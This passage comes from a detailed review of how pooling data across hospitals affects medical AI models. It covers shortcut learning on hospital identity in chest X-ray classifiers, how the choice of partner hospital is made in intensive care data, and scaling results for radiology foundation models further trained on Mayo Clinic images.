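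If pneumonia really is that much rarer at NIH, 21% is the better estimate of risk. But the hospital's identity doesn't help the network tell sick patients from healthy ones within NIH. It is also unreliable at a third hospital, where the network might assign a high or low starting risk depending on which training hospital's images the new ones happen to resemble.

In the extreme case, all the sick patients come from one source and all the others from another. Research on covid-19 came close to this. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 X-rays of covid-19 patients and 1,069 X-rays, taken before the disease emerged, of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. A network could therefore use any sign of when an image was taken to classify it. The same study cites work by DeGrave and colleagues in which networks relied on regions outside the lungs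 to classify most images.

### Did the networks use the clue?

If a pooled network uses the hospital as a shortcut, it should become more accurate for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and for healthy patients at the other. Compton and colleagues call these patients the shortcut group and everyone else the leftover group, for whom the network should become less accurate. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where pooling did harm, accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group.

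They also found that the worst of the four groups was part of the leftover group in 44 of the 47 comparisons where pooling had hurt. But the same was true in 48 of the 61 comparisons where pooling had helped, so this is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it first appears. Many models do poorly on sick patients at a hospital with little disease, whether or not they use a shortcut.

The networks' internal representations of images contained enough information to tell the hospitals apart. Compton and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to representations from networks trained to predict disease, and it distinguished the hospitals almost perfectly, even those that had contributed nothing to the network's training. The same representations predicted disease with only 70% to 80% accuracy, although the networks had been trained for that task. Still, a network can encode the hospital without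 using it to predict disease, so the changes in group accuracy are more important evidence.

Given only the 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of an image, a network could tell MIMIC or CheXpert images from NIH or PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy. It named the exact dataset 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. File formats may explain part of the first result. Dack and Dai (2025) note in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* that they received the NIH and PadChest images as PNG files and had to convert them to JPG to match the other two datasets. JPG compression leaves small patterns in an image that PNG does not.

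Dack and Dai tried to remove the obvious clues to each image's source. They gave all the files the same format and compression, cropped the images to the lungs and put black patches over the top corners, where most of the markers are. Their best network still identified the source of more than 99% of the images. It did nearly as well when given only heart and lung tissue, and was right for about 89% of images reduced to the outlines of organs. The outlines contain no scanner texture, so they may reflect differences between the patients, such as age or sex.

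### Equalising disease rates

One remedy is to make the disease equally common in both datasets, so that the hospital no longer predicts the label. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy patients' images from the dataset with less disease. For pneumonia in MIMIC and NIH, that means keeping all of the roughly 1,500 NIH pneumonia cases but only about 20,000 of the other images, and discarding more than 90,000 of NIH's 113,000 X-rays.

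Balancing raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where pooling had done harm. But the balanced pair of hospitals beat the single hospital in only 33 of those 45. Among the 61 comparisons where pooling had already helped, balancing made the results worse in 26. Across all 108, the number in which two hospitals did worse than one fell from 47 to 21. Balancing did little to reduce the harm from adding CheXpert, which occurred in ten comparisons before balancing and in eight afterwards.

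Some of the failures occurred because balancing discards training images. When the researchers kept the number of training images the same with and without balancing, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 16% of comparisons, down from about a quarter. They didn't try reweighting, which counts some images more heavily instead of discarding others, but they cite earlier work in which reweighting and balancing gave similar results.

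There is also a theoretical reason why balancing can fail. Suppose one hospital's scanner leaves a faint haze on the lungs that looks a little like pneumonia. Haze from that scanner is then weaker evidence of disease, even if both hospitals have the same rate of pneumonia. A network can therefore still do better by guessing the hospital from other features of the image, but it may make mistakes when that guess is unreliable. Compton and colleagues think this may explain their results for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), the label where balancing failed most often. The networks trained on that label encoded the hospital less clearly than the others did, with the hospital identifiable for 93% of images rather than 99%.

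In Zech's experiment, equalizing prevalence between the two hospitals removed the gap between internal and external scores, mostly by lowering the inflated internal score. Even if balancing doesn't produce a better model, it helps developers because the internal test then predicts performance elsewhere more accurately.

### Cutoffs and ranking

Worst-group accuracy depends on the cutoff above which a model reports disease. Compton's networks have one output for disease and one for its absence. The usual rule is to choose the larger, which amounts to a 50% cutoff. When a condition is rare, few patients get a predicted probability that high. This would explain why median worst-group accuracy was 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for an enlarged heart. No hospital would use a pneumonia detector that misclassifies 84% of the patients in any group. Many of the comparisons are therefore between two models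 that are unusable at that cutoff.

The choice of cutoff also suggests another explanation for the losses. Adding a hospital with little disease lowers the average risk in the pool, and a network may then lower its estimates for all patients without recognising which hospital they came from, as in the drop from 59% to 52% in the example above. Compton and colleagues found that, for most conditions, results got worse as the added hospital's disease rate fell relative to the original's, which fits both explanations. But a general drop in estimated risk would reduce accuracy for sick patients at both hospitals and increase it for healthy patients at both. The shortcut would change each group's accuracy in opposite directions at the two hospitals, which fits the 37 comparisons better.

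AUROC measured within one hospital does not detect either effect. If every NIH patient's score drops by the same amount, their ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but fewer sick patients reach the cutoff. A hospital could correct this by choosing its own cutoff, which is a mild form of local adaptation. The shortcut is therefore less worrying at a hospital with labelled cases for choosing a cutoff than at one that receives a model with a fixed cutoff.

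Pooling looks much better on AUROC. *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues, 2023) used the same four datasets and a fifth from Vietnam, VinDr-CXR, for a total of more than 610,000 X-rays. Networks trained with federated learning on all the images from four datasets significantly outperformed networks trained on a single dataset when tested on the remaining one. This held for all five test datasets and both architectures tested.

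They also repeated the comparison with equal amounts of training data. The shared network trained on 15,000 images from each of four datasets, and each single-source network trained on 60,000 images from one dataset. The table omits VinDr-CXR as a single source because it was too small to supply 60,000 images. The table gives AUROCs averaged over seven labels for one of the two architectures.

| Test dataset | Single sources, worst to best | Four sources, same total size |
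|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.846–0.869 | 0.870 |
| NIH | 0.707–0.740 | 0.739 |
| CheXpert | 0.730–0.765 | 0.745 |
| MIMIC | 0.745–0.769 | 0.766 |
| PadChest | 0.804–0.824 | 0.828 |

The mix was about as good as the best single source, except on CheXpert, where training on MIMIC alone was clearly better. As in Rockenschaub's intensive care experiments, mixing sources mainly protects a developer from relying on a single bad one.

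At hospitals that contributed training data, the benefit depended on how much data they already had. Joining the federation raised the average AUROC on VinDr-CXR, which had only 15,000 training images, from 0.887 to 0.944. It made almost no difference to the average for CheXpert and MIMIC, the two largest datasets. For pneumonia in CheXpert, it lowered the AUROC from 0.764 to 0.738. So added data sometimes worsens pneumonia detection on this measure too, and a better cutoff would not fix that because AUROC does not depend on the cutoff.

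These findings are compatible with Compton's. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues got their clearest gains at unseen hospitals and with four sources, while Compton and colleagues tested pairs of hospitals that had both contributed training data. Tayebi Arasteh's measure also didn't depend on a cutoff, unlike Compton's. The most direct way to find out how much the choice of measure matters would be to report both measures for the same networks as the number of pooled hospitals grows from two to four, which nobody has yet done.

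### Other architectures and unreliable labels

Compton and colleagues used only one architecture, DenseNet-121, and chose when to stop training by a score that ignored the hospital groups. They say that a larger network or a different stopping rule might have made better use of the added data. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, tried seven architectures on the same four datasets. All seven lost accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on, and the loss depended more on the pair of training and test datasets than on the architecture. The study didn't test pooling, because each model was trained on only one dataset, but it makes it less likely that Compton's results are specific to DenseNet-121.

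Rafferty and Rajan's AUROCs at unseen hospitals were far lower than Tayebi Arasteh's. A network of the same type trained on CheXpert scored 0.563 on MIMIC, compared with 0.769 in the equal-size experiment. Rafferty and Rajan had only about 14,000 CheXpert images after restricting the data to one view and thinning out the common classes, which may explain some of the difference. Their low scores are therefore probably a poor guide to how models trained on larger sets would perform.

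Fixed cutoffs failed badly in these tests. One network had an average AUROC of 0.944 on PadChest, where it was trained. On MIMIC, at the cutoffs chosen for PadChest, it flagged 99% of the patients who had a condition but correctly cleared only 5% of those who didn't. Its AUROC on MIMIC was 0.578, so a new cutoff would have helped very little.

The labels are also unreliable. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images each from MIMIC and CheXpert, whose labels come from software that reads radiology reports. Each radiologist agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. For images labelled as pneumonia, agreement was 40% to 45% in MIMIC and 15% to 35% in CheXpert. The software often labelled an image as pneumonia when the report had ruled it out. Some of the pneumonia cases that a network "misses" in Compton's test may therefore be wrongly labelled. Differences in labelling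 can also make disease rates appear to differ between hospitals. A network can then predict the labels better by recognising the hospital, just as it can when the rates really differ.

### Recent tests on eyes and breasts

Two studies from 2026 tested pooling on other kinds of medical images. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five architectures to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the eye. Pooling brought no gain: networks trained on two datasets and tested on a third had an average AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.702 for networks trained on one. The datasets had only 485 to 705 images each, and two sources give little variety.

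They also tested whether resetting the cutoff on local images can repair a network trained on one dataset. Resetting it with a tenth of the new dataset's images raised the share of healthy eyes correctly cleared from 51% to 67% but lowered the share of glaucoma cases detected from 73% to 61%, so the average of the two rose by only about two percentage points. The new cutoff was bound to be imprecise because it was set on 48 to 70 images, but the larger problem was that the networks ranked the new patients poorly.

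*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which pooling made a model worse. The researchers started with breast X-rays from a Canadian screening programme, in which 149 of 5,997 examinations were suspicious. To give their model more examples of disease, they added abnormal cases from two outside collections, one Chinese and one of scanned film. All the normal examinations still came from Canada. The AUROC on Canadian test patients fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644, and adding both collections lowered it more than adding one.

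This is the same problem as with covid-19. Every outside image was abnormal, so the model could learn to recognise outside images instead of disease. But here the AUROC fell within a single screening programme, so the damage went beyond a shifted cutoff. The shortcut may not be the only cause. The outside cases were mostly clear cancers confirmed by biopsy, while the Canadian label covered anything suspicious enough to recall a woman for further tests. Each training batch also contained exactly 20 abnormal examinations, and most of these probably came from outside, because the outside cases far outnumbered the Canadian ones. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues did not test adding normal examinations from the same outside hospitals.

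## Choosing which hospital's data to add

A hospital with too few patients to train a good model has to decide whose records to add. The choice matters because in intensive care, the best single source often matched a pool of three databases, and adding X-rays from a second hospital with a different disease rate could make a model worse. The choice is also hard because hospitals may spend years arranging access before they can try the records out. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tested whether a quick comparison of two hospitals' records can predict whether adding one hospital's records would improve the other's model.

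The researchers used 12 hospitals from eICU, the American intensive care database, each with more than 2,000 stays. Every hospital supplied 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing, and the models predicted death from the first 24 hours of data on a stay. Each added hospital contributed the same number of records, so differences in results between additions reflect which hospital the records came from. The researchers tried a logistic regression, a method based on decision trees and a neural network. They trained over 28,000 models, including repeated runs for every combination of hospitals.

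### How added records can move the training data away from the target

Suppose a hospital has 1,500 records of its own, at a distance of 0.1 from the patients it will treat. The distance isn't zero because the records are a limited sample and may be a few years old. The hospital then adds 4,500 outside records at a distance of 0.4. Three quarters of its training data now come from outside, and if distances combine linearly, the mixture lies at

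0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.325

The hospital now has four times as much data, but on average the data resemble its patients less. The added data reduce the learning curve's removable error but increase the penalty for distribution shift, and either effect can be larger.

A mixture's distance from the target hospital need not equal the weighted average of its sources' distances. If half of the target's patients are surgical, sources with 30% and 70% surgical patients both differ from it, but an equal mixture of the two has the same proportion of surgical patients as the target. Shen and colleagues measure distance with f-divergences, a family of measures for which the mixture is never farther from the target than the weighted average and may be much closer. They prove that adding a hospital moves the training data away from the target if the added hospital is farther from the target than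 the resulting mixture by a large enough margin.

To connect distance with error, they use an earlier theorem:

error at the target ≤ error on the training mixture + distance + λ

Here λ is the error on the mixture plus the error at the target, for the single model that makes this sum smallest. The theorem sets an upper limit on the error at the target but doesn't predict it. In the example, suppose λ is 0.02 and the error on the training data falls from 0.12 to 0.10 when the outside records are added. The limit rises from 0.24 to 0.445, but the actual error at the target could still fall from 0.15 to 0.13.

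Shen and colleagues used census data, where they had many more records, to show that adding data from elsewhere can make a model less accurate for its target location even when it improves accuracy overall. They trained models to predict income level from 4,000 South Dakota records, then added 12,000 from California. Accuracy in South Dakota fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for four of the five model types and did not fall significantly for the fifth. Accuracy rose on a test set drawn from both states. Proximity was also a poor guide to which state's data to add, since records from Louisiana helped in South Dakota as much as a mixture from nearby states did.

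### What adding a hospital did to AUROC

In the intensive care results, the effect of adding another hospital's records varied widely between pairs of hospitals. Adding hospital 443's records raised the logistic regression's AUROC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. Some hospitals would have done better using another hospital's records instead of their own. At hospital 73, a model trained on hospital 199's patients had an AUROC 0.06 higher than the local model's. Hospital 73's own data match its patients best, but only 1.9% of those patients died, compared with 5% to 10% elsewhere, so its 1,500 training records contain fewer than 30 deaths.

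Chance explains some of this variation. With about 30 deaths among 400 test patients, a single AUROC estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.05, and at hospital 73, with about eight deaths, it is closer to 0.09. The study's comparisons are more precise because it averages repeated runs and compares models at the same hospital. But the runs all draw on the same few thousand patients per hospital, so averaging cannot remove all the noise. A loss of 0.01 could easily be chance. The gain of 0.08 is more convincing, but it is one of 132 possible pairings, and a striking result picked from that many is likely to overstate the true effect.

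When a hospital's records worked well as a replacement for the target hospital's own, they also tended to work well as an addition to them. The correlation between the two changes in AUROC was 0.47. Part of this correlation arises because Shen and colleagues measured both changes from the same local model's score, so if chance made that score too low, both gains would look larger.

### Telling two hospitals apart

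To compute the similarity score, Shen and colleagues combined patients from the training and test hospitals and fitted a logistic regression to predict which hospital each patient came from. They then averaged the predicted probability of coming from the training hospital over that hospital's own patients. An average near 0.5 means that the model does no better than chance and the hospitals look alike, while an average near 1 means that it separates them easily.

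The score had a correlation of -0.30 with the change in AUROC when a model was trained at one hospital and tested at another, so models tended to transfer worse between less similar hospitals. The correlation is modest, as the score accounts for about 9% of the variation in the AUROC changes. The reported p-value of 0.0005 also makes it look more certain than it is, because the calculation appears to treat all 132 pairs as independent, although they involve only 12 hospitals.

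Transfer did not correlate significantly with differences between hospitals in age, sex or race, in death rates within those groups, or in overall death rate. Racial composition came closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.050, so these data can't rule out that it matters. Still, comparing tables of patient characteristics would have given a hospital little help in choosing partners.

A classifier can also recognise a hospital by features unrelated to which patients die, such as the laboratory tests the hospital routinely orders. Shen and colleagues left missing values unfilled to capture such differences. Two hospitals could then get a high score, meaning they look different, even if the same signs predict death at both. Including the outcome in the comparison barely changed the correlation (-0.300 with it and -0.301 without), perhaps because the outcome is only one of many variables.

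A hospital could at least screen possible partners using a small sample from each, because scores based on 100 patients correlated at 0.97 with those based on 2,000.

### The three closest hospitals and the three furthest

Shen and colleagues then used the score to choose three hospitals to add. They report results for two target hospitals, 199 and 443. At hospital 199, the logistic regression had these AUROCs:

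| Training data | AUROC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 alone | 0.842 |
| With the three closest hospitals | 0.855 |
| With the three furthest hospitals | 0.826 |
| With a mixture from all the other hospitals | 0.842 |

Shen and colleagues write "worst" for both sets of three in the text, but the 0.855 must belong to the closest three, which they report did best. The closest three also did best at hospital 443, although with the neural network even the furthest three slightly improved AUROC there.

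The order is what the theory predicts, but the differences from the local model are only 0.013 and 0.016. The score may also partly pick out hospitals whose data are useful to almost any target, rather than those most similar to a given target. Hospitals 167, 300 and 458 were the closest three for both targets, and hospitals 73 and 252 were among the furthest three for both, even though the two targets are very different (53% of hospital 443's patients are Black, while 96% of hospital 199's are White). Hospital 73 had so few deaths that it would be a weak source for any target, however similar its patients were.

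Adding data from the three closest hospitals changed the results for racial groups in opposite directions at the two hospitals. The gap in the table is the model's highest accuracy for any racial group minus its lowest.

| Target hospital | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 443 | 0.583 to 0.833 | 0.329 to 0.050 |
| 199 | 0.750 to 0.500 | 0.198 to 0.448 |

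At hospital 199, AUROC rose while accuracy for the worst-served group fell by a third, from 0.750 to 0.500. Shen and colleagues think small samples are the likely reason. Of the hospital's 2,529 patients, 42 are Black, 48 are in the category "Other" and three are Asian, so a test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients and eight in "Other". In a group of eight, misclassifying two more patients would produce that fall. The improvement at hospital 443, from 0.583 to 0.833, could be just as unreliable, since it would take only three more correct predictions in a group of 12. These figures are too uncertain to show whether choosing similar hospitals helps or harms minority patients.

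### Scoring hospitals without seeing their records

Even a sample of 100 patients contains private data. Fuentes, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination*, computed the score on encrypted records from the same 12 hospitals. Neither hospital in a pair sees the other's patients, and both must take part in decrypting the final score. The encrypted version ranked possible partners in nearly the same order as the unencrypted version, with an average rank correlation of 0.91.

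Fuentes and colleagues also tested the selections at all 12 hospitals. Adding data from the closest hospital raised AUROC at 10 of them, and adding data from the closest two or three raised it at all 12. With three added, the median gain was 0.020, compared with 0.008 to 0.014 when they chose partners by similarity in race, sex or age. Using 300 unencrypted records per hospital to choose partners gave a gain of 0.018, so the main benefit of encryption is privacy.

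These results are more encouraging than the score's weak link to the actual gains would suggest. Fuentes and colleagues report a linear coefficient of only -0.18 between the score and the change in AUROC from adding one hospital. This may be because most additions help a hospital that starts with only 1,500 records, so even a poor selection method usually succeeds. At hospital 243, the score failed and none of the other informed methods did well. The researchers suggest that picking three hospitals at random may be better there.

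### Outcome rates and groups of patients

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used the same 12 hospitals to test which additions help a particular racial group. They started with 1,000 patients at each hospital and added up to 1,000 more. The similarity score, computed within a group, had no significant relationship with the change in that group's accuracy. Adding more patients from the group didn't reliably help either. At hospital 458, every added source raised accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but nearly all lowered it for patients recorded as "Other".

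The best predictor Tan and colleagues found was the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will die and the share that does die. If a model predicts that 2% of a group will die and 10% do, it is wrong about at least 8% of the group, so its accuracy cannot exceed 92%. They therefore propose adding data from the hospital that reduces this difference most.

Some of that relationship follows from arithmetic, and a model can flag the right number of patients but choose the wrong ones. The rule is also little help in advance, because to apply it a hospital has to train a model on the combined records and test it on its own patients with known outcomes, and it could then measure accuracy directly. The finding helps explain why death rates didn't predict changes in AUROC in the earlier study by Shen and colleagues. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff.

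Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models after adding data and concluded that selection and calibration work best together. Their figures support this mainly for White patients, for whom recalibration raised the median gain in accuracy from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, and even the worst addition then improved accuracy slightly. For patients recorded as "Other", the median gain shrank from 1.2 points to 0.1, and the largest loss grew from 3.4 points to 13.0. The researchers fitted the calibration to 200 patients from the training mixture, few of whom would have come from the smaller groups.

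### Comparing what the models have learned

The classifier in the similarity score compares patients' recorded characteristics. It might be more relevant to compare whether the same signs predict the outcome at both hospitals. Sun, Zhang and Watkins (2025), in *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning*, train a model at each hospital and test it on the other's patients. Suppose hospital A's model is wrong for 24% of hospital A's patients and hospital B's model is wrong for 30% of the same patients, a difference of 6 points. If the difference for hospital B's patients is 2 points, the cross-learning score is the average, 4 points. A low score means that each model works almost as well at the other hospital as that hospital's own model.

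In simulations where the mix of patients' features stayed the same but the link between features and outcome changed, the cross-learning score tracked the change perfectly, while two standard measures that compare only features did not detect it. Sun and colleagues then tested the score in eICU with one target hospital and ten possible sources. The score classed six sources as likely to help and four as uncertain. Pooling the target's data with data from each of the six reduced error, averaged over both hospitals, by 4.1% to 7.3%. Pooling also reduced error with three of the four uncertain sources and increased it by 0.9% with the fourth, so the test included only one bad choice for the score to detect.

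Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Source Heterogeneity for Cluster-Structured Transfer Learning*, had a harder problem and more hospitals. They predicted suicide attempts over the following year among 636,758 patients at 27 Connecticut hospitals. Attempts were so rare that one hospital recorded only 12 and the median hospital 65. Their method compares the weights that each hospital's model gives to past diagnoses and groups hospitals with similar weights. It then builds a model for each target in three steps:

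1. It fits a shared model to the target and every source that appears useful.
2. It adjusts that model using only the sources in the target's group.
3. It corrects the result using the target's own patients.

The full method gave a higher AUROC than the target hospital's data alone at 25 of the 27 hospitals. At 21, it also beat a simpler method that omits the second step and treats all useful sources alike. The largest gains were at hospitals with little data. At one with 29 attempts, AUROC rose from 0.674 with local data to 0.759 with the simpler method and 0.805 with grouping, so most of the gain there came from borrowing other hospitals' data rather than from grouping them.

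Yin and colleagues mapped which hospitals were useful to one another and found two groups that broadly followed geography and the rate of suicide attempts. The state's two largest health systems each had hospitals in both groups, so a hospital that shared data only within its own system could miss some of its best partners.

### Why the closest hospitals may not make the best set

Ranking hospitals one at a time ignores how their data combine. *SourceSplice* (2025), a study of data selection for machine learning in general, starts from the observation that a source's benefit depends on which others are already in the training set. Three hospitals that resemble the target hospital may largely duplicate one another's data, while a less similar one could add kinds of patients that the others lack.

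*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* gives a reason to value some dissimilarity between hospitals. The researchers measured how closely models from different hospitals agreed about the same patients, and took low agreement as a sign that each hospital could contribute something new. In one comparison, the correlation between two hospitals' models was 0.481, but it rose to 0.874 without heart surgery patients. Based on the overall correlation, these hospitals would seem a poor match, although their models agreed about most kinds of patient. Choosing which patients to add might then work better than accepting or rejecting a whole hospital.

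The type of hospital can also matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers seven hospitals, five academic and two community. Training on all seven raised AUROC by an average of 0.04 for both types. Community hospitals gained slightly more, 0.05, from models first trained only on community data, but results varied too much between hospitals for that difference to mean much. Further training on increasing amounts of community data had a clearer effect, steadily worsening performance at the academic hospitals.

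The source dataset that looks best also depends on how the hospital measures performance. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) ranked image models trained on different datasets by how well they worked after further training on a new dataset. Almost none kept the same rank when the measure changed from accuracy to AUROC. On a set of breast images, one model ranked second by one measure and eleventh by the other.

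## Continued training on 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic

Instead of choosing a partner, a large hospital can take a foundation model that others have trained and train it further on its own images. This is a form of local adaptation, which hospitals also use for models built on patient records. Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, measured how the benefit grows with the number of images. They continued training two publicly available models on sets of 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million and 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. All the images came from one institution, so the experiment varies the amount of data but not its source.

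### How the two models learn

Both models are encoders, which turn an image into a long list of numbers describing its contents. A smaller model then uses those numbers for a particular task, such as detecting a broken rib.

MedImageInsight (MI2) learns from images paired with text. One network converts each X-ray in a batch into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the accompanying radiology reports. Training makes each X-ray's numbers more similar to those of its own report and less similar to those of the other reports. To match an X-ray with a report that mentions a broken rib, the image network has to learn what broken ribs look like. The researchers also trained a second version of MI2, pairing some images with short labels that named the tubes and lines in the patient's chest.

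RAD-DINO learns from images alone, so it needs no radiology reports. Training creates several altered versions of each X-ray, for example by cropping it, and feeds them to two copies of the same network, a student and a teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's output for a different version of the same X-ray. It also learns to match the teacher's output for patches that are hidden in the student's input. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Without reports, though, the model gets no indication of which details matter to a radiologist.

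Before the Mayo training, MI2 had learned from about 500,000 chest X-rays and 3.3 million medical images of other kinds, and RAD-DINO from about 840,000 chest X-rays. MI2 has 360 million weights, about four times as many as RAD-DINO's 87 million.

To test each encoder, the researchers froze it and trained a small classifier on its output. The main test used 2 million Mayo images, about 1.5 million to train the classifier and the rest to test it. GPT-4o, a language model, extracted the labels from radiology reports. The classifier was trained on the same 1.5 million images however few the encoder had seen. This was also true for the open versions of MI2 and RAD-DINO, which had not been trained on Mayo data, so they were a strong baseline with some local adaptation.

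### Small average gains at Mayo

Ilse and colleagues fitted the results with the curve

f(x) = αx^k

where x is the number of Mayo images used to train the encoder and f(x) is the AUPRC averaged over 20 tasks (19 findings and the absence of any finding). For MI2, α was 0.447 and k was 0.012. For RAD-DINO, α was 0.466 and k was 0.004. Ten times the data multiplies the score by 10^k, which is 1.028 for MI2 and 1.009 for RAD-DINO. A tenfold increase therefore raises the score by about 2.8% or 0.9% of its value. Starting from 0.50, that is a gain of 0.014 or 0.005.

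The curve has no upper limit, but AUPRC cannot exceed 1, so the curve must fail at some point. It is already slightly off at 3.5 million images, where the published constants give 0.536 for MI2 and 0.495 for RAD-DINO, compared with measured scores of 0.528 and 0.504. Rounding of the constants explains part of the difference. If the MI2 curve continued to hold, raising the average from 0.528 to 0.55 would take about 30 times as many images, or roughly 105 million. Reaching 0.60 would take around 150 billion. Ilse and colleagues conclude that simply collecting more images is not effective, and that developers should concentrate on the findings that models still detect poorly.

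Some of those findings improved far more than the average. The table compares the open models before and after training on all 3.5 million images. For MI2, it uses the version trained on reports without tube labels.

| Finding | Prevalence | MI2, open | MI2, after | RAD-DINO, open | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rib fracture | 2.3% | 0.451 | 0.518 | 0.428 | 0.461 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 2.6% | 0.768 | 0.816 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
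| Enlarged lymph nodes | 0.35% | 0.163 | 0.202 | 0.148 | 0.141 |
| Raised diaphragm | 2.1% | 0.423 | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.401 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 10.4% | 0.844 | 0.854 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
| Average of 20 tasks | | 0.503 | 0.528 | 0.496 | 0.504 |

MI2 improved on every task. RAD-DINO got slightly worse at detecting enlarged lymph nodes and a raised diaphragm, even though its new training images came from the hospital where it was tested. Noisy labels probably limit the lowest scores. Ilse and colleagues cite disagreement between radiologists, mistakes in the original reports and errors by GPT-4o, and more images would not correct any of these.

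For rib fractures, MI2 significantly beat its open version after training on 30,000 Mayo images, while RAD-DINO needed 100,000. Averaged over all findings, the researchers report significant gains with 100,000 images. The 30,000 figure is encouraging for hospitals with modest archives, but it includes only the images used to train the encoder. A hospital with only 30,000 X-rays could not also train a classifier on 1.5 million labelled ones, and nobody knows whether it would see the same gain.

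The curves also don't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. Both models trained for the same length of time at each dataset size, but that time rose from 20 minutes for 30,000 images to almost 41 hours for 3.5 million, so some of the gain may come from the longer training. The threefold difference in k doesn't show that learning from reports makes better use of data than learning from images alone, because MI2 is also the larger model. In *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which used brain scans from more than 200 datasets, larger models gained more from extra data.

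The amount of data a model needed depended on the task. When the researchers attached the encoders to a language model that writes radiology reports, both needed at least a million Mayo images to describe findings better than their open versions did. RAD-DINO needed only 100,000 to improve at spotting misplaced tubes, and training on all the images raised its score from 0.302 to 0.413, where 1 is perfect.

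Better labels could replace some of the images. When MI2 learned from reports alone, it needed about 100,000 images to beat its open version at detecting which tubes were present, but adding tube labels reduced that to about 50,000. Reports often omit tubes or mention them only briefly, so the labels gave the model information that it would otherwise have needed more reports to learn.

### Better on some outside images, worse on others

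Ilse and colleagues also tested the encoders on VinDr-CXR, the Vietnamese collection of chest X-rays, using about 9,000 images and seven findings. MI2's average AUPRC rose from 0.520 to 0.589 after training on all the Mayo images. RAD-DINO's average fell from 0.602 to 0.577, and it tended to decline as the number of Mayo images grew.

The researchers offer distribution shift as one explanation, since RAD-DINO's original training images may resemble the Vietnamese images more than Mayo's do. The original images came from several hospitals. According to *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), RAD-DINO's documentation lists MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest, the same American and Spanish datasets that Compton and colleagues pooled in pairs. None is Vietnamese, but a mixture may be more likely than one institution's archive to include X-rays like the Vietnamese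 ones.

The loss could also be catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. Ilse and colleagues see signs of it at the larger data sizes. They did not try mixing some of the original public images into the Mayo training, which would have been a good test because it should reduce forgetting. MI2 had seen fewer chest X-rays before the Mayo training, so it probably had less to forget and more to learn. After both models trained on the same Mayo images, the gap between their VinDr scores shrank from 0.082 to 0.012.

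The size of the loss is uncertain because the benchmark is small. The test set was a tenth of the images, about 900, and the rarest findings appear in only about 60 of them. The researchers also trained just one encoder of each kind on the full Mayo set and repeated only the classifier training, so the reported variation between runs leaves out chance differences in training the encoder. They add that the open RAD-DINO may have benefited from a lucky choice among the versions saved during its original training.

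RAD-DINO did much better in a second outside test, which involved outlining tubes and catheters in about 17,000 images from the public RANZCR-CLiP collection. The table gives the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between the predicted outline and the true one, so lower is better.

| Tube | MI2, open | MI2, after | RAD-DINO, open | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central venous catheter | 73.5 | 48.3 | 35.3 | 26.9 |
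| Feeding tube through the nose | 80.0 | 58.9 | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Breathing tube | 23.1 | 17.6 | 21.4 | 13.1 |
| Swan-Ganz catheter (in the heart) | 39.6 | 39.4 | 39.0 | 38.2 |

Training on the Mayo images therefore made the model better at one task on outside X-rays and worse at another. A tube probably looks much the same in any hospital, and 23% of the Mayo X-rays contain at least one. Radiologists have to judge how large an aorta must be to count as enlarged, and their threshold can vary between countries. This would explain the difference, although the experiment doesn't test it.

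In both outside tests, the researchers first trained a new classifier or outlining model on labelled images from the outside collection. The tests therefore show whether Mayo's images produce an encoder that another hospital can use with its own labels, but not how a finished Mayo model would perform at an unseen hospital. A good encoder may matter more when labels are few, which would fit MI2's larger gain on the small Vietnamese set. Pretraining also helped most with scarce data when partner institutions used their own data to test *nnFoundation* (2026), a set of models for three-dimensional scans.

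### What one institution can show about variety

The Mayo archive is varied in some respects. Its X-rays come from machines by 19 manufacturers, from inpatients and outpatients, and from 16 departments. But 87% of the images are of White patients and only 3% are of Black patients. Other single institutions also have a wide range of equipment. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (2026), a review of 67 studies, mentions three that each used 14 scanners at one centre.

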